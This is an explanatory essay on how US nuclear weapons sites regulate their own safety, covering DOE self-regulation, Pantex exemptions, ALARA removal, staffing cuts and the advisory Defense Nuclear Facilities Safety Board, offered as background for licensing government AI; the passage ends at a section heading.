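# Government nuclear and biological facilities that regulate themselves, and what they suggest about licensing government AI

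## What a licence does, and which government facilities need none

A nuclear licence is legal permission to build or run a nuclear facility. In the United States, licences come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which neither owns power reactors nor sells electricity. *U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD* (Ponangi and Lutz, 2025) lists 94 commercial power reactors and 29 research and test reactors under NRC regulation. Most of the sites that make American nuclear weapons need no NRC licence. The Department of Energy (DOE) owns them, hires companies to run them, and regulates their nuclear safety itself. Federal laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens are inspected by outsiders, but those inspectors also work for the federal government. A government that licensed powerful AI systems would likewise have to decide whether its own military and intelligence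 projects needed a licence.

### Four ways to oversee a dangerous facility

Under independent licensing, a facility may operate only with permission from a body that does not run it and that can inspect it, penalize it and stop its work. Garvey (2015) explained to the House science committee, in *NRC Licensing of Proposed DOE Nuclear Facilities*, that nobody may lawfully possess or use a reactor without an NRC licence. An applicant therefore has to satisfy the regulator before operating one, and has to wait if the evidence is insufficient.

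After that, the NRC inspects the facility and can fine the operator or suspend or revoke the licence. In March 1987, for example, it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators slept on shift, and the reactors stayed off for about two years. These powers lose much of their value if any one is missing, because inspectors who can't fine an operator or close a plant can only advise, and a regulator that never inspects a plant has to rely on what the operator tells it.

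Under self-regulation, the organization responsible for a facility writes the safety rules, approves operation and enforces the rules, and no outside body can refuse approval. The rules can still be binding, as DOE's nuclear safety regulations are. DOE also approves each of its reactors individually, in what it calls an authorization.

Under advisory oversight, an outside body can investigate a facility and recommend changes, but it cannot order changes, issue fines or close the facility. Congress created one such body, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, for defence nuclear sites in 1988.

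Sister-agency inspection is the inspection of one federal agency's facility by another federal agency, as when health department inspectors visit an Army pathogen laboratory. It is not sharply separate from independent licensing, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is also a federal agency and licenses a reactor at the Armed Forces Radiobiology Research Institute, a Defense Department body. That reactor counts as independently licensed because the NRC can withhold permission and its commissioners do not work for the Secretary of Defense. The reactor also shows that federal ownership alone does not exempt a facility from licensing. The exemption for weapons sites has a narrower source.

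### The agency that promoted what it regulated

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 and gave it sole control of atomic energy, weapons included, under heavy secrecy. In 1954 Congress let private companies into the field. From then on the AEC had to encourage a nuclear power industry and also decide whether that industry's reactors were safe enough to build.

Ponangi and Lutz describe the case that made the problem notorious. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, later known as Fermi 1, in Monroe County, Michigan. The AEC's own expert committee reported that it lacked the information to give assurance that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC withheld that report from its congressional oversight committee and from the Governor of Michigan. AEC chairman Lewis Strauss attended the groundbreaking while the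 application was still under review. The AEC then issued a "conditional" construction permit.

Congress responded in 1957 by requiring public hearings and the publication of reactor safety reports. Staff of the oversight committee had also raised the idea of separating the regulators from the promoters, but judged it premature for such a young industry. The AEC reached the same view in 1961.

By 1974 the imbalance between development and regulation at the AEC was hard to defend. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the report that accompanied the bill, called the AEC's regulatory division "weak and undernourished". The division had 1,400 of the agency's 7,439 staff. Its one laboratory was valued at $1.7 million, while all the AEC's technical facilities were valued at $9.7 billion. Even the research on reactor safety belonged to the development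 side, so the regulators relied on the people promoting nuclear power for much of their evidence.

President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. It abolished the AEC and divided its work between the NRC, which took licensing and regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which took nearly everything else. Both opened on January 19, 1975, and ERDA became part of the new DOE on October 1, 1977, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), a history by the official historians of the NRC and DOE.

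### What the split left outside

The weapons programme went to ERDA. The Senate committee expected ERDA to run it under the same security conditions as the AEC had, and in much the same way. The committee also asked for a one-year study of whether the programme belonged in the Defense Department instead, but that study did not cover whether the programme belonged under the new regulator.

Section 110 of the Atomic Energy Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, is the legal basis for leaving it out. Nobody needs a licence to build or operate facilities "under contract with and for the account of the Commission", or to process nuclear material on those terms. When Congress wrote the clause in 1954, "the Commission" was the AEC, which also issued the licences, so the clause spared it the formality of licensing its own contractors. After 1974 separate agencies handled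 licensing and contracting, and the clause had the much larger effect of keeping an independent regulator out. A federal district court in Texas confirmed in 1997 that "Commission" in this clause now means DOE. A parallel clause covers reactors that the Defense Department acquires for military purposes on the President's authority, along with the contractors who use them.

Congress did carve out exceptions. Section 202 of the 1974 Act, also in the U.S. Code, gives the NRC licensing authority over five classes of DOE facility:

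- demonstration liquid metal fast breeder reactors (the Fermi 1 family), when they supply a utility's system or serve to show that the design suits commercial use;
- other demonstration reactors on the same terms, except those that already existed when the Act took effect;
- facilities mainly for receiving and storing high-level radioactive waste from licensed activities;
- facilities whose express purpose is long-term storage of DOE's own high-level waste, unless they form part of research and development;
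- since 1998, plants under DOE contract that make mixed plutonium-uranium oxide fuel for licensed commercial reactors, unless the plant is for research or testing.

Later statutes add a few more, chiefly for waste: DOE would need the NRC's approval to build a permanent repository.

Whether a government facility needs a licence depends mostly on its purpose and hardly at all on how dangerous it is. The Senate committee explained the reactor and waste clauses by saying that these projects would lead to commercial use, so early NRC involvement would speed up later licensing. A DOE contractor needs an NRC licence to turn plutonium into fuel for a commercial reactor but not to turn it into weapon parts, though a fire or leak at either plant would threaten the neighbours in much the same way.

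The exemption covers companies as well as government employees, because companies do most of the work at DOE sites. Garvey describes two ways to qualify under the NRC's rules. A DOE prime contractor needs no licence for a reactor at a site the government owns or controls. A prime contractor or subcontractor can also qualify elsewhere, but only if the NRC finds that the law authorizes the exemption and that the contract terms give adequate assurance of public safety. Similar rules cover the nuclear materials that contractors handle. The exemption does not appear to cover a private company working on private land, outside DOE's oversight and control.

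The exemption's limits are still unclear, because neither the statutes nor DOE's rules define "prime contract". Garvey was not certain whether a cooperative research agreement, in which a company and DOE pursue a project together without DOE buying anything, would count. If the term is read broadly, a company could gain the exemption by signing such an agreement and building at a qualifying site.

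### The case for the exemption, and the conflict of interest

The oldest argument for exempting government facilities from licensing is secrecy. NRC licensing relies on public hearings and published safety evaluations, which could reveal secrets such as the layout of a warhead plant. This is a strong reason to close the hearings and use inspectors with security clearances, but a much weaker reason to have no outside regulator, because a regulator can keep secrets too.

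Urgency is another argument against outside regulation. A weapons programme works to dates set by the President and the military, and an outside regulator could delay a warhead for a year because of a problem with a ventilation system. Such delays are a real drawback, but any regulator with the power to stop work can cause them. Anyone who finds them unacceptable in principle is therefore rejecting independent licensing in any form.

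The argument from expertise was strongest in 1974. ERDA got the people who understood weapons plants and the laboratories that studied them, while the NRC had a small staff to regulate a civilian industry that forecasters expected to grow from 43 reactors to 1,000 by the end of the century. But agencies tend to develop expertise in what they are responsible for. The NRC knows a great deal about commercial reactors because Congress told it to license them, and it might have learned about plutonium processing the same way.

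Finally, the Secretary of Energy answers to Congress for the whole programme. If an outside regulator shared the decisions, the Secretary and the regulator could blame each other after an accident. A federal appeals court observed in 1979 that Congress had made ERDA responsible for ensuring that its own programmes did not harm public health. But Congress can hold a Secretary to account only for what it finds out, and under self-regulation most of that information comes from the Secretary's own department.

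But self-regulation faces the objection that broke up the AEC. The officials who must deliver the product also decide whether it is safe to keep delivering it, under pressure from people who mostly ask about delivery. DOE has always been open about this arrangement. In a notice about a committee it had set up to study outside regulation, the Department of Energy (1995) wrote that it "currently self-regulates many aspects of safety" at nuclear facilities. GAO, the audit office of Congress, testified in *Department of Energy* (1998) that DOE relied on its own staff, with few exceptions, to ensure safety across its complex. GAO reported that a later DOE task force listed an end to the "inherent conflict of interest from self-regulation" among the benefits of outside regulation.

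Senators in 1974 also saw the gap. Their remedy was an Assistant Administrator for Environment and Safety inside ERDA, with power to inspect and audit every programme, including weapons. They called this function "especially imperative" in noncommercial nuclear research, where the NRC would have no jurisdiction. The addition was sensible, but the new officer reported to the Administrator who ran the programmes, which is roughly the position the AEC's regulators had been in.

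### Why one agency struggles to enforce the law against another

If Congress repealed section 110, the NRC could require a weapons plant to get a licence, but it would still have trouble punishing DOE for ignoring the terms.

Part of the trouble is sovereign immunity, the doctrine that nobody can sue the United States, or collect a fine from it, unless Congress has consented by statute. Courts require that consent to be explicit and resolve doubts in the government's favour. So a law that lets a regulator fine "any person" may not cover a federal department, and a law can hold a department to its standards without letting the regulator collect a penalty. Even the duty to obey can be contested. DOE came under the federal hazardous-waste statute only after a court ruling in 1984. And where Congress does consent, a fine paid to the Treasury only moves federal money between accounts. Contractors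 are easier to sue or fine, since a private company does not automatically share the government's immunity.

The other part is the Justice Department's long-held view of the presidency. Executive agencies all answer to the President, so on this view the President or a delegate should settle disputes between them. The disputes don't belong in court, because a court needs two genuine adversaries and the agencies are part of the same executive branch. A 1979 executive order follows the same logic. Two agencies whose heads the President can dismiss at will must take a legal dispute to the Attorney General before going to court, unless a statute provides another way to resolve it. A regulator in that position can write a damning inspection report on a warhead plant, but whether the plant then stops may depend on someone who also wants the warheads on time.

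This is a large part of what makes prior permission valuable. A regulator who has to punish a sister agency after the fact must overcome immunity and the White House. A regulator whose signature the agency needs before it starts can simply not sign. (An agency determined to start anyway would bring all the same problems back, but it would have to break the law openly to do it.)

A facility's formal label, whether "licensed", "authorized" or "registered", therefore settles less than it seems to. Four questions get closer to how much outside control there is, and they apply to every case that follows:

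- **Who writes the rules?** An operator that drafts its own standards can also relax them when they become inconvenient.
- **Who checks?** This covers who employs the inspectors, and whether they can enter without the operator's consent.
- **Who can stop the work?** A power to recommend a halt does not count, and neither does a power that the head of the programme can overrule.
- **Who learns the result?** The NRC publishes its safety evaluations. The Army ran eight reactors between 1957 and 1976 on the strength of hazard reports that the AEC reviewed internally and approved out of public view.

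## How the Department of Energy regulates its own weapons sites

DOE divides the regulation of its weapons sites among several offices, some of them a good deal closer to the production schedule than others.

### Who does what

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous part of DOE under the Secretary of Energy, makes and maintains nuclear weapons. NNSA has field offices of federal employees at its sites, and each office oversees the contractor that runs the site. At Pantex, the Texas plant where technicians assemble and dismantle warheads, the contractor is PanTeXas Deterrence.

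NNSA's federal staff is small for its budget. In *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*, NNSA administrator Williams (2026) asked Congress for $32.8 billion for fiscal year 2027 and expected to employ 1,992 federal staff, about one for every $16 million. Those staff handle budgets, contracts and construction projects as well as safety.

A separate part of DOE, the Office of Environmental Management, cleans up old weapons sites such as Hanford in Washington State. It has its own field offices and contractors.

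Headquarters also has staff who assess sites and investigate violations, two functions that DOE put into an Office of Enterprise Assessments in 2014. These staff don't run any production programme, though they still work for the Secretary. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Safety Regulatory Framework* (2010) justifies such offices on the grounds that reviewers with no management responsibility for an activity can give an independent view of it.

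### From hazard analysis to permission to operate

DOE's main nuclear safety regulation is 10 CFR Part 830 (Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations), and its Subpart B requires a safety basis for the more hazardous nuclear facilities. A safety basis consists of the approved analysis of a facility's hazards and the controls the facility must maintain to be allowed to operate. The requirement covers three categories of facility, which NNSA's *Safety Basis Report* (2013) defines by how far significant harm could reach. Harm could extend off the site in category 1, elsewhere on the site in category 2, and only to the immediate area in category 3.

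At Pantex, for example, technicians work on warheads in rooms called nuclear explosive bays. Regulating a bay starts with the contractor, whose engineers work out what could go wrong there, such as a fire, a dropped component or an electrical fault. They estimate the harm from each accident and choose controls to prevent or limit it. They record this work in a documented safety analysis. In a companion document, the technical safety requirements, they turn the controls into limits on daily work.

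Much depends on the engineers' assumptions. The Board (DNFSB) keeps resident inspectors at Pantex who publish weekly reports. DNFSB's *Pantex Plant Activity Report for Week Ending March 27, 2026* (2026) describes a security officer who lost consciousness while driving and hit a concrete beam support. The plant's safety analysis treats certain vehicles as no credible threat to nuclear facilities, on the assumption that a driver who loses control will have time to regain it. Nobody had analysed what would happen if the driver passed out. The crash was not near a nuclear facility. The inspectors had been questioning the assumption before the crash and continued to do so afterwards.

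The NNSA field office then checks both documents against a DOE review standard, and it can attach conditions to its approval. It attached conditions in February 2026 when it approved a revised safety basis for the plutonium facility at Los Alamos, according to DNFSB's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending February 20, 2026* (2026). The contractor then had 60 days to submit a plan to implement the new version, as Exchange Monitor's *Los Alamos gets plutonium safety basis approved by NNSA, DNFSB says* (2026) reported.

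Before a new facility starts up, or an old one restarts after a long shutdown, the contractor and DOE each carry out a readiness review to confirm that the documented controls are in place. DOE then authorizes operation.

Once the bay is running, the technical limits govern daily work. Some cap the amount of combustible material in a room, and others apply when equipment fails a check. DNFSB's *Pantex Plant Activity Report for Week Ending March 20, 2026* (2026) describes a broken seal on an infrared flame detector in a Pantex bay. Inspectors use the seals to see whether a detector has moved out of position. The failed check put the bay into a "limiting condition", under which the contractor allowed only the work needed to remove hazardous material from the room before anyone touched the detector.

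DOE can also loosen a limit. DNFSB (2026) reported that in early 2026 the manager of NNSA's Sandia field office let the contractor temporarily exceed administrative limits on radioactive material at a research reactor.

The hardest part is keeping the safety analysis accurate as the work changes. When the contractor changes a procedure or a piece of equipment, it must check whether the change stays within what DOE approved. If so, it can proceed on its own. Otherwise, the change raises an "unreviewed safety question" and needs DOE's approval. The contractor must also declare a "potential inadequacy of the safety analysis" when it finds that the approved analysis may be wrong.

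DNFSB's *Pantex Plant Activity Report for Week Ending March 13, 2026* (2026) describes a vacuum fixture that Pantex engineers had designed for lifting a component. They had calculated the fixture's strength from the component's weight, but technicians were also using it to pull the component loose when it stuck, and more than once they saw the tooling bend. The contractor stopped using the fixtures, declared a potential inadequacy and began redoing the calculations with the actual loads.

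The process worked there, but only after technicians had watched the tool bend. Its weak point is that the contractor decides whether a question arises. DNFSB's *Pantex Plant Resident Inspectors Activity Report for Week Ending April 24, 2026* (2026) found that Pantex engineers had made that decision for a subcontractor's job using assumptions that did not match the work the subcontractor did.

### When the calculated dose is above the guideline

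For a serious accident, the analysis ends in a number: the radiation dose to a person at the site boundary. DOE Standard 3009, the department's guide to writing these analyses, compares that dose with a guideline of 25 rem. (The rem is a unit of radiation dose. DOE's limit for a worker is 5 rem in a year.) The calculation multiplies four things:

dose = material at risk × fraction made airborne and breathable × fraction that escapes the building × dose per gram released

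The last term depends on the weather, the distance to the boundary and the form of the material. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

Suppose a fire could reach 100 kilograms of plutonium and would turn one part in a thousand, or 100 grams, into breathable particles. Suppose also that each gram released would give the person at the boundary 0.5 rem. If all of it escaped the building, the dose would be 50 rem, twice the guideline. The contractor must then name controls that reduce the dose and meet DOE's most demanding grade, "safety class".

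Filtered ventilation that let through 1 percent of the particles would cut the dose to 0.5 rem, but only if the fans kept running. If the fire follows an earthquake that knocks out their power, the contractor can count only on walls and doors to contain the particles. If those let out 60 percent of the particles, the dose is 30 rem, which is still above the guideline.

DOE can now withhold approval until the contractor installs fans that would survive the earthquake, which may take years. It can instead lower the building's plutonium limit from 100 to 80 kilograms, which would reduce the dose to 24 rem but also reduce how much work the building can do. The contractor can also revisit its assumptions. If better evidence showed that the walls and doors would let out only 45 percent, the dose would fall to 22.5 rem with no change to the building.

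DOE can also approve the facility at 30 rem. The 25 rem figure is a guideline for choosing controls and has never been a legal limit on accident doses. For an existing facility, the department can accept a higher number if the contractor explains why the available controls fall short and sets out interim measures and planned improvements. This flexibility is sensible because the calculation combines several cautious assumptions, and because shutting a facility that stabilizes plutonium can create other hazards. But the officials who judge whether 30 rem is tolerable belong to the organization that needs the facility's output. At the Los Alamos plutonium facility, the Board has long been concerned about whether ventilation would keep working through an accident (DNFSB, 2025).

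### Fines from the department that pays the bills

DOE's power to fine contractors comes from the law that protects them from liability for nuclear accidents. Under that law, the Price-Anderson Act, the government indemnifies the companies that run its nuclear sites, with coverage of $11.961 billion per incident in 2010. Congress renewed the arrangement in the Price-Anderson Amendments Act of 1988 and in return required DOE to enforce its nuclear safety rules against those companies. DOE published the enforcement procedures, 10 CFR Part 820, in August 1993 and began enforcing the rules in 1995.

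DOE's enforcement staff investigate suspected violations. The department can then issue a preliminary notice with a proposed fine, consider the contractor's reply and issue a final notice. The statute set a maximum fine of $100,000 per violation per day, which DOE now adjusts for inflation, and it also provides criminal penalties. A non-profit contractor's total fines for a year are capped. At weapons sites, the NNSA administrator signs the notices under Part 820 after considering the enforcement director's recommendation. This means the official who decides whether to penalize a warhead contractor has also promised Congress faster warhead deliveries.

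Under Part 820, DOE fines only contractors and their suppliers, although Part 830 also binds its own personnel. Part 820 has no penalty when a field office approves a poor safety analysis or headquarters declines to pay for new ventilation.

DOE is also the contractor's only customer, so it can penalize the company by paying it less as well as by fining it. It reimburses a site contractor's allowable costs and pays a fee on top, much of which can depend on a yearly performance grade. Suppose a contractor can earn $50 million in fees. A $500,000 fine would take 1 percent of that, while the officials who grade its performance could withhold $5 million without proving that it broke any regulation. They can cut the fee for late deliveries as well as for accidents, so the contractor has to guess whether a delay or an accident would cost it more.

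The department sometimes cuts a contractor's fee instead of fining it. After a waste drum packed at Los Alamos burst in an underground repository in 2014, NNSA withheld most of the laboratory contractor's fee for that year and proposed no fine. The lost fee probably cost the contractor more than any fine would have. But a fee cut depends on the agency's overall view of the contractor as a customer, while a notice of violation records which rule the contractor broke.

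DOE's funding decisions limit what either penalty can fix. If a contractor needs a new fire-suppression system, DOE usually has to fund it, so fining the contractor for the old one does little good when DOE has put the money into production instead.

### Orders that DOE can rewrite on its own

DOE sets requirements mainly through regulations and orders. Regulations such as Part 830 have the force of law, and DOE normally has to publish proposed changes and take comments on them. Orders are internal directives that bind a contractor because DOE lists them in the contract, and DOE can rewrite them without a public process.

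DOE set out Project Velocity, a review of about 80 of these orders to speed up weapons work, in a memo of October 17, 2025. The directors of the weapons laboratories argued for it at a conference in January 2026, according to Wilden's *At Nuclear Deterrence Summit, Lab Directors Frame Regulatory Reform*. They complained that DOE had written many rules in response to particular incidents and then found them almost impossible to remove. As a result, they said, reviews piled up and projects followed special DOE requirements where ordinary commercial construction standards would do. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, called the pace of change "breathtaking". He also warned that the reforms would last only if the laboratories delivered more while still protecting workers and the public, because a later administration could bring the old rules back.

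NNSA also has an argument from urgency. Williams told Congress that the United States faces two near-peer nuclear rivals for the first time, and that several of NNSA's big construction projects had "embarrassing" delays and overruns. Some of NNSA's uranium and lithium work still takes place in Manhattan Project buildings. If slow reviews keep workers in those buildings longer, the reviews themselves make workers less safe.

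Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors the Livermore laboratory, answers that the "particular incidents" behind the rules were often serious accidents or security failures, and that the resulting rules made the sites safer. It also objects that DOE has told the public little or nothing about which orders are under review.

The laboratory directors are probably right that some of the 80 orders are unnecessary, since any rulebook that grows after every accident will include some rules that are not needed. But outsiders can't judge a deletion without knowing which rule was removed and what it was for. The review was still under way in June 2026, when Exchange Monitor's *DOE reviewing orders under “Project Velocity” to accelerate nuclear enterprise work* (2026) reported that a Los Alamos deputy director had described it to the county council without naming the orders. Even the Board wrote in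 March that it could not identify which safety standards to review that year.

### Removing "as low as reasonably achievable"

The well-known principle of keeping radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA, is being dropped. Radiation rules set a dose limit, and ALARA adds a duty to keep doses as far below that limit as is practical. Workers might, for instance, put lead blankets over equipment or spend less time near it. ALARA is based on the assumption that any dose carries a risk proportional to its size.

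Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Department of Energy Seeks to Eliminate Radiation Protections* (2025) quoted an internal memo that proposed removing the ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") principle from all DOE directives and, after a rulemaking, from Part 835, the regulation on workers' radiation exposure. Camacho's *DOE eliminates Eisenhower-era radiation standard to boost nuclear projects* (2026) reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright initialed the memo on January 9, 2026. The stated reason for urgency was private companies' work in DOE's reactor pilot programmes, but the directives also cover weapons workers.

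The memo's drafters expected the change to "reduce the economic and operational burdens on nuclear energy" and to fit the scientific evidence. Some specialists in radiation protection agree that ALARA is out of date and subjective, since nobody can say exactly when a dose is low enough. A 2025 report from Idaho National Laboratory concluded that DOE could drop ALARA, save money and still protect workers. Campbell, Jochim and Noble (2026) pointed out in *Radiation Standard Shift Might Add Complications For Cos* that the dose limits themselves would stay.

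However, workers have mostly received doses far below those limits. According to High Country News' *The Nuclear Safety Protections in Federal Crosshairs*, they could receive up to five times more without ALARA. Bradley Clawson, who handled highly radioactive material in Idaho for over thirty years, used ALARA to argue for respirators and extra shielding, though he conceded that it slowed planning. Without ALARA, a worker who wanted a lead blanket could no longer cite a rule and would have to rely on a manager's goodwill unless the dose came near the limit.

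How much that matters for health depends on the effect of low doses of radiation, which scientists still dispute. The largest study of this effect followed more than 300,000 nuclear workers in three countries and found that death rates from certain cancers rose with cumulative exposure. This finding is decent evidence for keeping the principle.

Accounts of where the change stands don't quite agree. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) said DOE made its rewrite in 2025 without a public rulemaking. But a January 21, 2026 news report cited by Campbell and colleagues still described ALARA as the department's standard, and a DOE spokesperson told High Country News that spring that the department was "still evaluating" which changes it needed. The most likely explanation is that DOE had decided on the direction but had not finished changing the texts.

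On July 1, 2026, the NRC also proposed replacing ALARA in its own rules, while keeping the dose limits (NRC 2026). It was acting under an executive order, so its independence from DOE did not shield it from the President's policy. But the NRC published its proposal as a draft rule, whereas the public learned of DOE's decision from a leaked memo.

### Regulations that would expire by default

In April 2025 President Trump ordered DOE and other agencies to put expiry dates on many of their energy regulations. DOE responded on May 29, 2026, with a "direct final rule", which takes effect automatically unless someone raises a serious objection. Under the rule, each covered regulation would lapse on a set date unless the Secretary extended it.

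The Department of Energy (DOE) exempted its central safety regulations, Parts 820, 830 and 835, from automatic expiry. DOE explained in *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) that these parts underpin the Price-Anderson indemnity and that expiry dates might have "a chilling effect on the market". Companies do not want to run nuclear sites if the basis of their accident cover might vanish.

The Department of Energy's list of regulations that would expire unless renewed included Part 708, which lets contractor employees seek a remedy if their employer retaliates against them for raising safety concerns. Self-regulation depends heavily on these employees, because a technician who sees a fixture bend may know about it long before any inspector does. Tri-Valley CAREs objected that a protection like this should not disappear because officials missed a deadline. DOE's supporters could reply that the Secretary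 can renew any useful rule, and that a deadline forces somebody to check whether it is useful. That is reasonable if someone does check, but inaction would have the same legal effect as a decision to repeal.

The direct final rule would have taken effect on July 13. DOE withdrew it after receiving adverse comments, according to *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating*, an analysis by the law firm Foley & Lardner. Public comment has at least delayed the expiry dates, but an identical proposal remains open, so DOE can still adopt them through the ordinary process.

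### Exempting Pantex from Part 830

DOE can still waive Part 830, even though the sunset rule does not cover it. Part 820 lets a senior department official exempt a facility from a nuclear safety regulation if, among other things, the exemption poses no undue risk and special circumstances justify it.

In the week ending March 13, 2026, NNSA's Pantex field office endorsed a request to exempt existing facilities in one guarded area from all of Subpart B, which contains the safety basis requirements. Workers use the area to hold and move nuclear explosives and special nuclear material, a category that includes plutonium. Two weeks later, the field office had received NNSA's approval. NNSA had recently granted the same exemption to a project called the Material Staging Capability.

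DNFSB's *Pantex Plant Resident Inspectors Activity Report for Week Ending May 15, 2026* (2026) says the field office then told the contractor that the approval "immediately relieves" it of Subpart B in those facilities, including the technical safety requirements and the process for unreviewed safety questions. Managers assured the inspectors that most existing practices would continue until the contractor had worked out changes. But the contractor will no longer declare violations of technical limits or potential inadequacies in the analysis for work there, so an error like the one with the vacuum fixtures would no longer trigger a declaration in these buildings.

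Despite the exemption, a DOE explosives standard still requires the contractor to analyse hazards and put controls in place. Pantex has until now met that standard by relying on its documented safety analysis, so it will need a separate hazard analysis if it retires that document. The inspectors asked how the contractor would judge future changes without an approved analysis. In mid-May the field office and the contractor were still working out how to implement the exemption. DNFSB (2026) reported that it was also undecided whether the contractor would still have to inspect the buildings for cracked concrete, leaks and combustible clutter.

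In March the field office also endorsed a related request and explained why. DOE requires Pantex to review its estimates of earthquakes and other natural hazards every ten years, and to upgrade existing buildings if necessary. The field office wanted to drop this requirement for existing nuclear facilities because the buildings were robust, the inspection programme was adequate and the area's seismic hazard varied little. It judged that the reviews would take time and money "without a commensurate increase in safety".

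It may be right. Pantex is not in an earthquake-prone area, and storing closed weapons is simpler than taking them apart. But confidence that the hazard has barely changed comes from reviews like the ones the field office wants to end. The case for relaxing one requirement also relied partly on a building inspection programme, and the other exemption had put that programme in doubt for part of the site.

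NNSA has used such waivers before. In January 2003 it exempted work on the W88 warhead from Part 830, but only until July 2004, according to an earlier DNFSB letter. The Board's inspectors mention no end date for the 2026 exemption.

### Fewer federal overseers

A safety basis also needs federal staff who can read it critically and walk through the building to see whether the contractor follows it. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) reported that the Office of Environmental Management, which runs the cleanup programme, went from 1,272 federal employees in fiscal year 2023 to 856 at the end of fiscal year 2025. The office had said in 2023 that it needed 1,515. In 2025, 409 people left, 312 of them through the Trump administration's deferred resignation programme, which paid employees for a time after they agreed to go.

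The losses included people who check the engineering. The office had 36 nuclear engineers in October 2023, according to GAO's earlier count, and 19 two years later, with 23 positions vacant. Government Executive's *Nuclear waste oversight at risk as staffing vacancies mount, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that 44 percent of positions were vacant for facility representatives, the federal employees who watch contractors' daily work. At the Carlsbad office in New Mexico, which oversees the underground waste repository, all four facility oversight jobs were vacant, according to NOTUS's *Trump Administration Pushed Out Nearly Half of Its Nuclear Waste Cleanup Team*.

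At Hanford, where about 13,000 people work, federal staff fell 31 percent in a year, from 305 to 209. Cary reported in *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed staff* that officials considered 59 vacancies across the cleanup programme of high concern because the posts are key to safety. Officials also told GAO that no vacancy had yet stopped work. That is some reassurance, but a shortage of inspectors rarely stops work, because inspectors are the people who would ask for it to stop.

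DOE kept work going partly by shifting some tasks to the site contractors. It was also reconsidering how many federal staff it needs, and a lower target would reduce the number of vacancies without any hiring. The American Nuclear Society (2026) reported a proposed level of 950, at which the same 856 people would leave only about a tenth of the posts empty.

GAO's figures cover the cleanup programme and exclude NNSA, which runs the active weapons sites and is also short of staff. According to a news report that the Los Alamos Study Group reproduced, NNSA's Los Alamos field office had about 75 percent of its planned staff in May 2026, and many of the employees it expected to lose next oversaw contractor safety. The staffing plan did not allow for the laboratory's growing workload. Williams wanted Los Alamos to make at least 100 plutonium pits, the cores of warheads, by the end of 2028.

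With fewer federal staff, DOE has to rely more on contractors' own systems for finding and reporting their mistakes. GAO examined several of these systems in the cleanup programme and recommended that the office running the programme define what makes a system effective and set measurable criteria for judging it. DOE agreed with the recommendation.

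## The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board: powers, record and loss of access

The Board, whose inspectors reported the bent tooling at Pantex, is the only federal agency outside DOE responsible for checking nuclear safety across the weapons complex. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), it has about 110 staff to oversee roughly 100 facilities at ten sites.

Congress created the Board in 1988. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had made lawmakers doubt that DOE could keep its own plants safe without outside scrutiny, and the waning of the Cold War had eased the pressure to put production first. Congress made the Board an adviser to the Secretary of Energy rather than a regulator. The Secretary remained both "operator and regulator" of the sites, in the words of the statute.

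### What the Board can do

DNFSB's *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023) reproduces the chapter of the Atomic Energy Act that gives the Board its powers. The Board should have five members, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms for five-year terms. They must be experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same party. None may work for DOE or have a significant financial tie to the department or its contractors.

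The Board's jurisdiction covers DOE nuclear facilities that operate for national security purposes, along with most of DOE's nuclear waste storage. Congress excluded the Navy's reactor programme, the transport of nuclear explosives and materials, and "the safety of atomic weapons". Despite the transport exclusion, the Board has examined how Los Alamos moves radioactive material within its site. The weapons exclusion means the Board doesn't judge whether a warhead's design is safe, though it oversees the buildings where technicians dismantle warheads.

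Within those limits, the Board can investigate accidents and unsafe practices, hold hearings, issue subpoenas and station inspectors at the sites. It reviews the design of each new facility before construction begins, but neither an objection from the Board nor its failure to act may delay the work. The Secretary may also reject the Board's advice, but is legally bound by its reporting requirements.

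The Board's work depends on information. The Secretary must give the Board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information it considers necessary, regardless of the hazard category DOE has assigned to a building. Contractors must cooperate in the same way to the extent that their contracts provide for it or they consent.

### From a draft to the Secretary's decision

The Board's most formal tool is a recommendation to the Secretary, which follows a fixed procedure:

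1. The Board sends the Secretary a draft with its findings and supporting data, and the Secretary has 30 days to comment.
2. The Board sends the final version and publishes it, and the public has 30 days to comment.
3. The Secretary accepts or rejects the recommendation, in whole or in part, within 45 days of publication. The Board can allow another 45.
4. If the Secretary rejects any of it, the Board must reaffirm or revise what it asked for. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, publish the reasons and report them to six congressional committees.
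5. DOE has 90 days to produce an implementation plan for whatever the Secretary accepted, or 135 if it explains the delay to Congress. It then has a year to carry out the plan, after which it must tell Congress why it needs longer.

The Board's most recent recommendation, from January 2024, proceeded at the usual pace. The Board had found that Los Alamos was not analysing certain accidents that could happen while radioactive material was being transported, such as a vehicle going off a steep cliff. GAO reported that the Secretary accepted the recommendation that May and sent a plan in October, about nine months after the Board made the recommendation.

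After accepting a recommendation, the Secretary can still decline to carry it out by reporting to the President and Congress that it would cost too much or would affect DOE's ability to meet the yearly requirements for the weapons stockpile. Production can therefore lawfully take priority over a safety measure that the Secretary has already agreed to.

When the Board finds an "imminent or severe threat" to public health and safety, it skips the draft and the comment periods. It sends its recommendation to the Secretary of Energy and the President at the same time, with a copy to the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary of Energy advises the President, who decides. The Board then publishes the recommendation, subject to the rules on classified information, and the President must tell Congress the decision and the reasons.

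This is much faster, but the law sets no deadline for the President's decision, and the Board can't halt the work in the meantime. The NRC can order a commercial reactor to shut down, as it did at Peach Bottom.

### What advice has achieved

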